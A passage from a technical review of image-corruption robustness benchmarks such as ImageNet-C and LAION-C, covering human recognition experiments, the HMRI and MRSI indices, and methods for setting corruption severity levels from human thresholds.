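Hu and colleagues started with 50 transformations from the ImageNet-C code and Albumentations, a library for altering images. They kept the 31 that matched a checklist of computer vision hazards and could vary continuously. From these, they picked eight that represent different hazards: contrast, defocus blur, brightness, frost, JPEG compression, Gaussian noise and two colour changes, RGB and colour jitter.

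For each of the eight corruptions, the researchers paired 1,000 photographs with versions corrupted at randomly chosen settings. About 2,000 people, recruited online, saw pictures for 200 ms each, followed by a noise mask, and answered whether the picture showed a car. Five people judged each picture, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. The experiment produced 40,000 answers on corrupted pictures and 40,000 on the originals.

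Hu and colleagues used these answers to find a tolerated range for each corruption, meaning the amounts of visual change that don't affect people:

1. Calculate the visual change of every corrupted picture and sort the pictures into intervals of equal width.
2. Work out human accuracy in each interval and smooth the results.
3. Use a one-sided binomial test in each interval to check whether accuracy is lower than on the original pictures.
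4. End the range at the smallest visual change where the drop is statistically significant.

The paper's wording of the last step is ambiguous, but *Reliability Requirements*, a web page that applies the method to object detection, also describes this step as a test for a significant drop.

A second range covers consistency, which is how often people give the same answer for the corrupted picture as for the original, right or wrong. Nobody saw both versions, so consistency is calculated by comparing answers from different people. A repeat of the experiment used four corruptions on CIFAR-10's small images. The table shows where each range ends.

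| Corruption | Accuracy, ImageNet | Consistency, ImageNet | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| RGB | 0.82 | 0.67 | |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | |

The numbers in the first column differ between corruption types, so the scale is not a true common yardstick. Human accuracy dropped under colour jitter when 52% of the information was left, but under defocus blur only when 2% was left. If a designer set level 5 of every type at a visual change of 0.85, then by these figures level 5 would be past the human limit for colour jitter, contrast, RGB and frost, but within it for the other four.

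The value for defocus blur may be high because VIF adds up information from coarse and fine detail, and blur removes the fine detail first. A blurred car can lose most of its VIF information and still keep its outline, and in the experiments described earlier, a coarse pattern was enough for people to tell animals from cars.

### How much of the spread is real

The gap between 0.48 and 0.98 is large, but part of it could come from the way Hu and colleagues defined the end of a range. A significance test responds to the number of answers as well as to the size of the drop. In an invented example, people are right on 95% of clean pictures, and their accuracy falls with visual change as follows:

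| Visual change | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 94% | 93% | 91% | 87% | 75% |

If the measured accuracies match these exactly, the tolerated range ends at a different point for each number of answers:

| Answers per interval | Accuracy needed for a significant drop | End of the tolerated range |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 88% or less | 0.8 |
| 125 | 91% or less | 0.7 |
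| 500 | 93% or less | 0.6 |
| 5,000 | 94% or less | 0.5 |

The threshold can fall anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8 for the same people and pictures. Hu and colleagues collected 5,000 answers on corrupted pictures for each corruption type, which would be 125 per interval if divided evenly among 40 intervals. But they drew the corruption settings at random, so some intervals probably had many more answers than others, and the intervals with the most answers differ between corruption types.

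Toxicologists have the same problem when they look for the highest dose of a chemical without a significant harmful effect. *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* notes that studies with low statistical power, such as those with small groups, tend to report higher "safe" doses. *Relative robustness of NOEC and ECx against large uncertainties in data* describes the usual alternative, estimating the dose that produces an effect of a fixed size. For corrupted pictures, this would be the visual change at which accuracy falls by, say, 5 points, or a recognition threshold at 50% or 75%. Collecting more answers makes such an estimate more precise but doesn't systematically raise or lower it.

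Ending the range at the first significant interval can also make it too short. If accuracy were unaffected in the first 20 intervals and each were tested separately at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. Smoothing lowers this risk because each estimate then also draws on neighbouring intervals, but it's hard to say by how much. The value of 0.48 for colour jitter is somewhat suspect for this reason. In the Tübingen experiments, removing colour altogether lowered people's accuracy by only about 2 points, although the comparison isn't exact because colour jitter usually changes brightness and contrast too.

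Having only two possible answers makes early losses harder to detect, because people who can't see the object still guess right half the time. In the example above, when the recognized share falls from 90% to 82%, accuracy falls only from 95% to 91%. With 16 categories, the same loss would lower accuracy by 7.5 points instead of 4. The task is also easy, since seeing four wheels and a windscreen is enough to answer. This probably helps people more under blur than under corruptions that hide parts of the outline, so a different task might change the order of the corruptions in the table as well as the values.

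On the same task, ResNet-50 correctly separated cars from everything else in 99.2% of ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise images, although it misclassifies about 71% of noisy images when it has to choose among all 1,000 classes. Cars make up only about 1% of ImageNet's classes, so if the test images followed that mix, a model that always answered "not a car" would score about 99%. The human experiment avoided this problem by using equal numbers of car and non-car photographs.

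The consistency results are another reason for caution. For the contrast corruption, the range ends at 0.77 when measured by accuracy but at 0.28 when measured by whether people give the same answer as before. Chance may explain some of this difference, because the consistency baseline came from only 50 pairs per corruption, the 5% with the least visual change. For six of the eight corruptions, however, the two values are within 0.07 of each other.

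Hu and colleagues tested whether their ranges apply to new photographs by drawing two random subsets, each with 60% of the pictures, and comparing the smoothed curves with those for the full set. The curves agreed for all eight corruptions. This is a weak test because each subset is part of the data it is compared with. Comparing two separate halves of the pictures would have been more demanding. The ranges don't carry over to very different images. On CIFAR-10, all four limits are lower, and the limit for JPEG compression goes from the highest of the four to the lowest.

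None of these problems alone explains the spread, and only an unlucky combination of them could turn one common limit into values as far apart as 0.77 for contrast and 0.98 for defocus blur. But the individual values are rough, and they should not be used as recognition thresholds because they mark the point where people start to do detectably worse, which can be far from the point where half of the objects become unrecognizable. People also saw each image for only 200 ms, and could probably tolerate more corruption if they had more time.

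### Complete curves for 14 corruptions

Huakun Shen and others from the same group ran a larger experiment that measured the whole decline in accuracy instead of using the two-way task. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, 7,718 people chose from the 16 everyday categories that Geirhos and colleagues had used, again after seeing each picture for 200 ms. They gave about 70,000 answers on corrupted pictures and 50,000 on originals, roughly 16 per person. With so many participants, a few unusual observers can't distort the average much.

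The 14 corruption types were:

- from ImageNet-C: shot, impulse and Gaussian noise, glass, defocus, motion and Gaussian blur, brightness and frost
- from Albumentations: plain blur, median blur, colour jitter and a change of hue and saturation
- from the Tübingen experiments: uniform noise

Shen and colleagues wanted to measure accuracy at every amount of visual change, but corruption functions have no setting for visual change. They therefore drew settings at random from the whole parameter range, applied them to photographs, calculated how much each picture had visually changed, and sorted the pictures into 40 bins by that amount. The bins don't need to be equally full because the researchers calculate accuracy separately for each one, though the estimates are less certain for bins with fewer pictures.

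They then fitted a smoothing spline, a flexible curve, to the accuracies and constrained it never to rise. Unlike the psychometric formula, a spline doesn't assume an S shape. The curve starts at the accuracy on clean pictures, which helps where data are missing. For example, shot noise grows so quickly with its parameter that the random settings filled only 59% of the bins, mostly towards the severe end. The left part of that curve therefore depends heavily on the starting point and the rule that accuracy can't rise.

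The curves decline slowly up to a turning point, then fall much faster. For uniform noise, human accuracy starts to fall noticeably at a visual change of about 0.8. The turning points and slopes differ across dissimilar corruptions, which is evidence that visual change isn't a common scale for comparing them. This evidence is better than the tolerated ranges because it comes from a harder task and from whole curves instead of the outcome of a significance test.

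### HMRI and MRSI

The area under a curve is the average accuracy when every amount of visual change between 0 and 1 counts equally. Shen and colleagues use such areas in two indices that compare a model with people. Let h(v) be human accuracy at visual change v, and m(v) the model's accuracy:

- human area = ∫ h(v) dv
- model area = ∫ m(v) dv
- human lead = ∫ max(0, h(v) − m(v)) dv
- model lead = ∫ max(0, m(v) − h(v)) dv

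All the integrals run from 0 to 1. The Human-Relative Model Robustness Index (HMRI) and the Model Robustness Superiority Index (MRSI) are then:

HMRI = 1 − human lead / human area

MRSI = model lead / model area

HMRI is 1 if the model is at least as accurate as people at every amount of visual change. MRSI is 0 if the model never does better than people. In an invented example with five equal parts of the scale:

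| Visual change | 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90% | 88% | 85% | 70% | 30% | 72.6% |
| Model | 85% | 75% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 62.0% |
| Human lead | 5 | 13 | 25 | 20 | 0 | 12.6 |
| Model lead | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2.0 |

HMRI is 1 − 12.6/72.6, or 0.83, and MRSI is 2.0/62.0, or 0.03. Keeping the two indices separate prevents the model's lead on the most damaged pictures from cancelling out its losses on the less damaged ones.

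HMRI and MRSI depend on the scale as well as on the accuracies. Squaring visual change would keep the pictures in the same order but give more weight to severe damage. In this example, HMRI would fall to 0.80 and MRSI would double to 0.07, with the same people, model and pictures. Visual change doesn't track difficulty equally well for every corruption, so an HMRI of 0.8 may not describe equally large gaps for frost and blur.

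None of the 21 models, the newest of which is from 2023, reached an HMRI of 1 for accuracy on Gaussian noise. The three best models were more accurate than people only above a visual change of about 0.85. The largest remaining gap between models and people was on blur corruptions.

The published indices also reveal the average human accuracy, which the paper shows only as curves. Subtracting the human lead from the human area leaves the same quantity as subtracting the model lead from the model area, so:

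human area = model area × (1 − MRSI) / HMRI

An ordinary ResNet-50 gives these results:

| Corruption | Model area | HMRI | MRSI | Implied human area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median blur | 53.2% | 0.635 | 0.000 | 84% |
| Glass blur | 46.8% | 0.569 | 0.003 | 82% |
| Frost | 42.9% | 0.521 | 0.011 | 81% |

The three human averages are within 3 points of each other, while the network's span more than 10. This is some evidence that visual change works as a rough scale for people, but it covers only three corruptions, and similar averages can come from different curves. Frost's average is within about a point of glass blur's, but Shen and colleagues don't find that its curve matches those for blur.

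### How much of the scale ImageNet-C covers

ImageNet-C's five fixed settings per corruption leave gaps in the visual change scale. Shen and colleagues compared nine of its corruption types, including Gaussian blur, an extra type, with their own test sets. The table shows the share of bins that contain at least 20 images.

| Corruption | ImageNet-C | Toronto test set |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 59% | 100% |
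| Gaussian blur | 56% | 97% |
| Defocus blur | 54% | 92% |
| Shot noise | 46% | 59% |
| Frost | 44% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 44% | 87% |
| Impulse noise | 38% | 64% |
| Motion blur | 33% | 97% |
| Glass blur | 33% | 95% |

ImageNet-C has 250,000 images per corruption type and the Toronto sets have 50,000, so the gaps don't come from a shortage of images. Adding more photographs at the same five severity levels would fill few of the empty bins. A designer would have to add levels between or beyond the existing ones.

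Gaps in the range of visual change that ImageNet-C covers can affect how models rank. The dataset has almost no Gaussian noise images with a visual change below 0.5, so being good at mild noise barely raises a model's score. Two versions of NoisyMix, a training method that adds noise, have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, but the newer version has a larger area under its curve. Of two networks trained on images with altered textures, SIN scores higher than SIN_IN_IN on ImageNet-C but has a smaller area under its curve.

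Shen and colleagues attribute both changes to the missing mild images. That explanation fits, but two changes among 21 models is a modest effect. Neither ranking is correct for every use. A benchmark for cameras that mostly produce light noise should include mild images, while one for extreme conditions can reasonably leave them out as long as people can still recognize the objects.

### ImageNet-C and the tolerated ranges

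Hu and colleagues also compared ImageNet-C's range of visual change with the range people tolerated in the car task. ImageNet-C's range is wider for brightness and narrower for Gaussian noise, defocus blur and frost.

For defocus blur, ImageNet-C covers a narrower range than people tolerate because it leaves out mild images and stops before people begin to fail. According to Shen and colleagues, it has no defocus images with a visual change below 0.2 or above 0.8, while the tolerated range runs from 0 to 0.98. For Gaussian noise, ImageNet-C mainly lacks mild images. Its noise images fill 44% of the scale and start at about 0.5, so if the filled bins are adjacent, they end near 0.94. This is close to the human limit of 0.91, but the estimate is too rough to show which is higher.

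Some of ImageNet-C's brightness images go beyond the range that people tolerated, which is surprising because brightness is the easiest of the benchmark's corruptions for models. Most brightness images have a visual change between 0.4 and 0.8, within the limit of 0.87. The exceptions are probably photographs that were already bright, where further brightening turns large areas white.

The comparison shows that the same five severity levels cover different parts of the human range for different corruptions. At level 5, a visual change beyond the tolerated range does not necessarily make an object unrecognizable.

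### Corruptions that share a human curve

Shen and colleagues found two groups of corruptions within which human accuracy curves were statistically indistinguishable:

- noise: shot, impulse, Gaussian and uniform noise
- blur: plain, median, Gaussian, glass and defocus blur

The blur group excludes motion blur. Brightness, frost, colour jitter, and the change of hue and saturation each have their own curve.

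Within a group, a researcher can reuse human data. For example, someone who has measured human accuracy under Gaussian noise can estimate it for ImageNet-C's shot noise. They calculate the visual change of the shot noise images at each level and read the expected accuracies off the Gaussian noise curve. Covering ImageNet-C's 15 types would then take 12 separate human curves, because its three noises could share one curve, and defocus and glass blur another.

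Shen and colleagues also suggest a quick way to find further groups. Participants see pairs of corrupted pictures and say whether both have the same corruption. If they do no better than chance, the two corruptions probably affect recognition in the same way. Each pair of corruptions takes less than a minute to check, and the total experiment time falls from about 5.5 hours to 5 minutes. Shen and colleagues point out that the method misses corruptions that look different but are equally harmful. A short test can also miss a difference that people would notice with more trials.

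The groups apply only to people. The networks did about equally well under Gaussian and uniform noise below a visual change of about 0.8, but better under uniform noise above that level. A designer who matches noise types for people therefore can't assume they are matched for models.

The evidence for the groups is weaker than "indistinguishable" suggests. Shen and colleagues treat two curves as the same if their 83% confidence intervals overlap. That percentage is reasonable because, in simulations reported in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, checking whether 84% intervals overlap came closest to an ordinary significance test at the 5% level, while 95% intervals overlapped far too often. But overlap means only that a test found no significant difference. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists as a common error the belief that overlapping intervals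 show two populations to be the same.

For example, suppose that at some level of visual change people are right on 80% of pictures with Gaussian noise and 72% with shot noise, with 125 answers for each. The 83% intervals are about 75% to 85% and 67% to 77%. Because they overlap, the rule would group the two noises together despite the 8-point difference. The real intervals are probably narrower, since a smoothed curve also uses answers from neighbouring bins, but a difference of several points could still go unnoticed.

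To show that two curves are close enough, a researcher has to decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable, then show that the real difference is smaller. With a limit of 5 percentage points and an accuracy near 80%, this takes about 1,100 independent answers per corruption at each level of visual change tested, if the true accuracies are equal. That is feasible at one or two levels near the threshold, where a mismatch matters most. Until someone does this, the noise curve is a good first estimate for a new kind of noise, but it could be off by several percentage points.

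Together, the two Toronto experiments provide human data on visual change for ten of ImageNet-C's 15 corruption types, all but fog, snow, pixelation, zoom blur and elastic transformation. Researchers could probably add the first three in the same way, although VIF models distortion as a weakened signal plus noise, which fits snowflakes and pixel blocks less well than ordinary blur. Zoom blur and elastic transformation move parts of the picture, so their human curves need a horizontal axis other than VIF.

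## Setting severity levels from human thresholds

To set severity levels, a designer reads a psychometric curve in reverse, choosing the share of images that people should recognize and then finding the strength that produces it. If all corruption types use the same shares, level 3 fog and level 3 noise are equally hard for people. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix a target share for each level, such as 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%.
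2. Solve each type's fitted curve for the strengths that give those shares.
3. Round the strengths to settings that the corruption code accepts.
4. Show new images at those settings to new observers and compare the results with the targets.

The targets work best as shares of the images that people recognize without corruption, after correction for guessing. If they were shares of all images, errors caused by doubtful labels and tiny objects would count as effects of the corruption. For example, if people recognize 85% of the clean images, a 90% target means that they recognize 76.5% of all images after corruption, which corresponds to an accuracy of 78% with 16 possible answers.

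### A worked scale

One curve that is easy to solve uses the logarithm of the strength in a logistic function. If r is the recognized share:

r = 1 / (1 + (strength / a)^(1/s))

strength = a × ((1 − r) / r)^s

Here a is the 50% threshold, and a larger s means that recognition declines more gradually. In an invented example, a type of noise has a = 0.40 and s = 0.25. For a target of 90%, (1 − r)/r is 1/9. Raising that to the power 0.25 gives 0.577, and multiplying by a gives a strength of 0.231. The strength is 0.40 for a target of 50% and 0.693 for a target of 10%.

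In the same example, a blur has a threshold radius of 8 pixels and s = 0.5. A designer who knows only the two thresholds might set the blur levels at the same multiples of the threshold as the noise levels, from 0.58 to 1.73.

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target share | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Noise strength | 0.231 | 0.324 | 0.400 | 0.494 | 0.693 |
| Blur radius at the same multiples | 4.6 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 9.9 | 13.9 |
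| Share recognized at those radii | 75% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 25% |
| Blur radius from the blur's own curve | 2.7 | 5.2 | 8.0 | 12.2 | 24.0 |

Matching the thresholds makes the blur and the noise equally hard for people only at level 3. The blur is much harder than the noise at level 1 and easier at level 5. Solving the blur's own curve for the radius at each level gives a wider range of radii and matches the difficulty at all five levels.

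The outer levels are also the least certain, because they depend on the slope, which takes far more trials to estimate than the threshold. If the designer used s = 0.30 for the noise when the true value was 0.25, level 3 would stay at 0.40, but level 5 would move to 0.773, where people recognize 6.7% of images instead of the intended 10%. The choice of S-shaped function also matters more at the outer levels, so the experiment should include strengths close to the planned levels 1 and 5.

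Solving the function fitted earlier to the Tübingen noise data in the same way gives width = 0.36 × √(log₂(1/r)), which puts the five levels at noise widths of 0.14, 0.26, 0.36, 0.47 and 0.66. These values apply only to faint greyscale pictures shown for a fifth of a second.

Even two kinds of noise measured in the same unit can need different strengths to be equally hard for people. In *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision*, Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021) mixed photographs with noise and measured the proportion of signal in the mixture, from 0 (only noise) to 1 (only the photograph). Their 20 observers reached 50% accuracy at 0.255 with independent pixel noise, but needed 0.315 with noise that formed cloudy patterns. Eight neural networks showed the opposite order, needing 0.535 with pixel noise and 0.446 with cloudy noise.

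### Rounding and validation

Rounding does little harm if the available settings are closely spaced. With whole-pixel radii of 3, 5, 8, 12 and 24, people would recognize 88%, 72%, 50%, 31% and 10% of the blurred images in the example. On images a seventh as wide, the exact radii would range from 0.4 to 3.4 pixels, and rounding to whole pixels would make levels 2 and 3 identical.

Some corruption types may never reach the hardest target. People might still recognize 40% of the pictures at JPEG compression's lowest quality setting, for example. The designer can then make the top level milder for every type or leave that type without a level 5. Calling its strongest setting level 5 would make that level easier for people than level 5 of the other types.

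Validation needs new photographs, because the fitted curve partly reflects the pictures used in the first experiment, and new participants, because the first group has had practice. *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks* provides a design for measuring the effect of practice, with a staircase procedure on new images before and after four training sessions with images in noise.

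The designer should also decide in advance how far accuracy can be from its target. Showing that accuracy is within 5 points of a target near 50% takes about 860 independent answers per condition, if the true accuracy equals the target. For 75 conditions, that is about 64,500 answers, or 107 hours at six seconds each. Testing only levels 1, 3 and 5 would take 64 hours. If a level misses its target, the designer can refit the curve with all the data, but must then test the revised level with another set of new images and observers.

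### Equal steps in accuracy or in strength

The levels between the mildest and the strongest can follow several rules. For the noise in the example, with the ends fixed at 0.231 and 0.693, three rules give these recognized shares:

| Spacing | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps in recognized share | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Equal steps in strength | 90% | 64% | 36% | 19% | 10% |
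| Equal ratios between strengths | 90% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 10% |

Equal steps in strength don't keep the share of images people recognize matched across corruption types. Applied to the blur, they give recognized shares of 90%, 50%, 26%, 16% and 10%, so at level 2 people would recognize 64% of the noisy images but 50% of the blurred ones. Equal ratios of strength keep the shares matched for this family of curves, whatever the slope, as long as the shares match at the first and last levels. Equal steps in recognized share work for curves of any shape and are the safest default for comparing corruption types. Equal steps in strength make more sense for an engineer who wants to know how a camera performs as noise increases.

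Equal steps in a parameter also don't give equal steps in visual change. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, drawing brightness settings evenly from the parameter range put most images between 0.6 and 0.9 on that scale.

Changing the spacing of severity levels in an existing benchmark would make old scores hard to compare with new ones. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) reports that ImageNet-C-style levels are unevenly spaced on image quality metrics and that some corruption types behave irregularly. It keeps the levels unchanged and gives PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS values for each one. Adding measured human accuracy for each level would make these values much more useful.

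Human ratings of picture quality are a weaker basis for severity levels because they can confirm that level 4 looks worse than level 3, but not that its objects are harder to recognize. *DistortBench* (2026) takes 25 of its 27 corruption types and their five levels from KADID-10k, an older image quality collection, and cites human judgments as support for those levels.

### Where the top level should lie

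An experiment has to include corruption strengths at which people can only guess, because fitting the curve requires them, but the benchmark doesn't have to include them. At a 10% target, corruption doesn't preserve the labels of nine out of ten previously recognizable images.

Researchers who use existing scales already drop such conditions. *SwordBench* uses level 4 of Gaussian and shot noise for its detailed tests and leaves out level 5, although the model's accuracy drops most there.

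If the aim is to preserve labels, the target for the top severity level should be much higher, perhaps 75% or 80%. Targets of 95%, 90%, 85%, 80% and 75% would put the noise levels in the example at 0.192, 0.231, 0.259, 0.283 and 0.304. Levels 4 and 5 would then differ by only 7% in strength, and showing reliably that level 5 is harder would take about 1,100 answers at each level. Three levels at 95%, 85% and 75% would be more practical.

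The main argument for a harder top level is that good models may soon make almost no errors on a mild benchmark. Stronger corruption solves this problem, but partly by adding images whose labels people can't check. Designers who want the extra difficulty can report harder levels separately, so that they don't affect the main average.

### One strength per type or one per image

The same corruption setting can have opposite effects on two photographs. ImageNet-C's level 3 brightness adds 0.3 to pixel brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. In a bright photograph, a white bird at 0.9 against a sky at 0.8 disappears because both values reach the maximum of 1. In a dark photograph, a cat at 0.15 against a wall at 0.05 becomes easier to see because both get brighter and the difference between them stays the same. Hu and colleagues cite this dependence on the image as a reason to describe damage by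 its visible effect instead of by the parameter.

Photographs also differ in how much noise can be added before people stop recognizing them. Suppose one has a threshold of 0.25 and another a threshold of 0.55, both with steep curves (s = 0.1). At the same noise strength of 0.40, people would recognize the first photograph 1% of the time and the second 96% of the time. To make both recognizable 90% of the time, the designer would use strengths of 0.20 for the first and 0.44 for the second.

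Measuring a threshold for each photograph is useful only if thresholds are similar across people, and Jang and colleagues found strong evidence that they are. In their second experiment, 20 observers watched 800 photographs emerge slowly from pixel noise and pressed a key when they could name the object. The average thresholds from half of the observers correlated at 0.94 with those from the other half. By the standard formula for combining observers, about six people per photograph would be enough for a correlation of 0.90.

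A network's thresholds can't yet replace human ones. Training VGG-19 on noisy images raised the correlation between its thresholds and the human ones from 0.24 to 0.53, which still accounts for only about 28% of the variance in human thresholds across photographs.

The absolute thresholds from this experiment are less certain than the ranking. The signal rose by 0.025 every 0.4 seconds, so a person who took 0.8 seconds to react would get a threshold 0.05 too high. Jang and colleagues also calculated thresholds only from correct answers, and watching a picture become clearer can delay recognition. A designer could use this quick method to find which photographs tolerate more noise, then use a separate test at fixed noise strengths to set the average.

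Hearing researchers use a similar two-part method. *Applicability and Normative Data for an Arabic Matrix Sentence Test* measured how loud each word had to be for listeners to understand it in noise, then made hard words louder and easy words quieter. It limited each change to 3 decibels to keep the sentences natural. The spread of thresholds was expected to fall from 3.0 to 1.2 decibels, assuming that changing a word's level shifts its threshold by the same amount. A similar limit for photographs would prevent a few unusual pictures from getting extreme settings.

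In *Dorsal and ventral stream visuoperceptual processing deficits in Lewy body disease*, McCann, Coleman and colleagues (2026) set blur levels separately for each picture. Their test of blurred objects had to be neither too easy nor too hard for patients with different degrees of dementia. They started with 44 pictures at 11 blur levels and kept 20 pictures after pilot tests, dropping those that were too easy, too hard or very variable between people. For the remaining pictures, they removed some of the strongest blur levels at which nobody in the pilot had named the object.

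Some adjustments to severity don't require human observers. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, scales effects such as the length of motion blur to the typical distance between heads in each picture. A 10-pixel blur merges the heads in a distant crowd but hardly affects a close-up, so blur length relative to head spacing measures the effect better than length in pixels. A designer could similarly scale ImageNet-C's blur and pixelation to the size of the object. Even with this scaling, *CrowdCC* doesn't treat its three severity levels as equally hard across corruption types.

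Calibration by image is better for preserving labels, because it can keep nearly every picture recognizable. However, a level no longer stands for one physical condition, since real fog doesn't become thinner when the object is a small bird. Calibration by image also takes a lot of data. Testing each of 1,000 photographs on six people under 15 corruption types means 90,000 trials. For a benchmark that simulates a particular camera or weather condition, a fixed strength is more appropriate, with unreadable images marked individually.

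### LAION-C, a scale built with human observers

LAION-C is a useful test of these choices because its designers considered human difficulty. Li and colleagues grouped 285 ImageNet classes into 16 everyday categories, removed ambiguous photographs by hand and kept 273 per category. They then applied six corruption types at five levels to produce 131,040 images.

| Type | Effect | Level 1 → level 5 |
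|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a small photograph of similar colour | Tiles 4 → 28 pixels wide |
| Glitched | Shifts parts of the picture sideways and separates the colours | 4 → 20 regions |
| Vertical Lines | Redraws the picture in short coloured strokes | 224 → 60 columns |
| Geometric Shapes | Covers the picture with overlapping shapes | 150 → 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Pastes on 16 × 16 pixel patches of other photographs | 100 → 1,200 patches |
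| Luminance Checkerboard | Changes the brightness of alternate squares | ±50 → ±150–255 |

Mosaic at level 1 has 56 tiles across, and ImageNet-C's strongest pixelation, level 5, has 56 blocks across. Each mosaic tile also adds distracting detail. Li and colleagues intended observers to be nearly perfect at the mildest levels, so people can probably name the everyday category in most of ImageNet-C's level 5 pixelated images.

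The 19 observers each judged 600 pictures, 300 for each of two corruption types, giving 11,400 answers in total. They viewed each picture, 5 degrees wide, for 2.5 seconds, which is much closer to a careful look than the fifth of a second in the Tübingen experiments. Each corruption type and level received about 380 answers on average, enough for a standard error of 2.6 points if the answers are independent. Observers earned a bonus for each block with more than 90% correct, which most of them probably could not achieve on corrupted pictures.

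The table shows accuracy averaged over the five levels. The model is EVA-G, the best of those that Li and colleagues list.

| Type | Average observer | Best observer | EVA-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 70.8% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 97.2% |
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 48.8% |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 53.6% |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
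| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |
| All six | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% |

The severity levels are not equally hard for people across corruption types. Evenly spaced targets from 90% to 10% would give an average accuracy of about 53% for every type, but the human averages range from 29.1% to 71.0%. The design rule only required the top level to reduce either people or ViT-B, a standard vision model, to guessing, so people could still do well at a type's top level.

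The "best observer" figure of 55.2% is the average of the best human score on each of the six types; nobody judged all six. The same calculation using the best listed model for each type gives 70.5%, so the gap in this comparison is about 15 points.

EVA-G leads the average observer by 20.5 points, and about 94% of that lead comes from Luminance Checkerboard, Geometric Shapes and Stickers. On Mosaic and Glitched, people and the model score almost the same. The overall lead therefore depends heavily on the mix of corruption types and how strong each one is. These results don't settle whether accuracy beyond the human level should count in a model's favour.

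### Training a model on the corruptions

Li and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images altered with their own corruptions. Its accuracy on the strongest Vertical Lines images rose from 19.4% to 90.0%, so most of those images still contained enough information to identify the label.

| Level 5 images | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Glitched | 93.4% |
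| Luminance Checkerboard | 92.5% |
| Vertical Lines | 90.0% |
| Geometric Shapes | 73.7% |
| Mosaic | 47.7% |
| Stickers | 14.3% |

On the strongest Stickers images, the trained model reached 14.3% accuracy, not far above the guess rate of 6.25%. Li and colleagues point out that better training might recover more, so this result doesn't prove that the label information is gone. The figure is also less certain than those for the other types, because the five Stickers results average 61.0% but the paper's summary gives 67.4%. For the other types, the two averages differ by no more than about 1.5 points.

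At level 5, stickers hide about 92% of the object and Geometric Shapes hide about 93%, yet the trained model does far better with shapes, possibly because a star or a square is easy to tell apart from the photograph beneath it, while a sticker adds real fragments of other objects. The share of the object hidden would therefore be a poor common severity scale for these two types.

People's recognition should still set the top severity level, because a model's high accuracy after training doesn't show that people can recognize the object. Li and colleagues think models identify heavily covered images partly from the background, so a model might label an image "fish" because it contains water.

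### Re-sorting existing levels

Researchers can also keep a benchmark's images and regroup them by human difficulty. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, did this with the Tübingen group's published data. They took 65 combinations of distortion and strength, each judged by four people, and scored them with:

score = (average log-odds when distorted − average log-odds when clean) / standard deviation when clean

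The log-odds of an accuracy p are ln(p / (1 − p)). Clean pictures had average log-odds of 2.14 with a standard deviation of 0.28, so a condition with 75% accuracy scores about −3.7 and one with 50% scores about −7.6. Every score uses the same clean average and standard deviation, so the scores rank conditions in the same order as their average log-odds.

A clustering method then sorted the conditions into four bands, from almost clean to unrecognizable. Xu and colleagues left out the hardest band, which contained the 11 conditions where people did no better than chance. In their data, an eidolon distortion, a filter that keeps only fine detail, and a Gaussian blur of 5 pixels were about equally hard, although they look very different.

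People's wrong answers followed more similar patterns across conditions in the same difficulty band than across conditions with the same kind of distortion (effect sizes of 0.60 and 0.16). Some of the similarity among easy conditions may be chance, because they produce few errors. The result still supports grouping images by human difficulty when comparing how people and models fail.

The same approach would work for ImageNet-C. A researcher could measure human accuracy in all 75 conditions and sort the conditions into bands by accuracy, so that level 5 fog might share a band with level 3 noise. This preserves the official files and every published result for a single condition. But if no fog setting is hard enough for the top band, that band will have no fog.

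The calibration of a new or re-sorted scale applies only to images made in the same way. *Back to Source* (2026), which tests models that adapt while in use, applies LAION-C's corruptions at their default levels but draws the mosaic tiles from 5,000 photographs instead of 50,000. The tiles from this smaller pool probably match the original colours less well, so a level 3 mosaic may be harder to recognize than the one Li and colleagues showed to people.

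## Estimating how many top-severity images are unrecognizable

Level 5 probably makes only a minority of images unrecognizable under most corruption types, but the evidence doesn't support a precise percentage for any of them. This matters most for studies that test only at level 5, such as *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*. If 15% of ImageNet-C's 750,000 level 5 images were unrecognizable, viewers couldn't confirm the labels of 112,500 images.

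The table gives rough estimates for four corruption types, for viewers who have unlimited time and choose among everyday names. The estimates exclude photographs that people misname even without corruption. They are judgments from indirect evidence, and a direct test could easily overturn them.

| Level 5 corruption | Unrecognizable images | Closest human evidence | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
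| Fog | 5–40% | Faded grey pictures; photographs mixed with cloudy noise | Weak |
| Gaussian noise | 5–20% | Faded grey pictures in uniform noise; dog breeds in Gaussian noise | Moderate |
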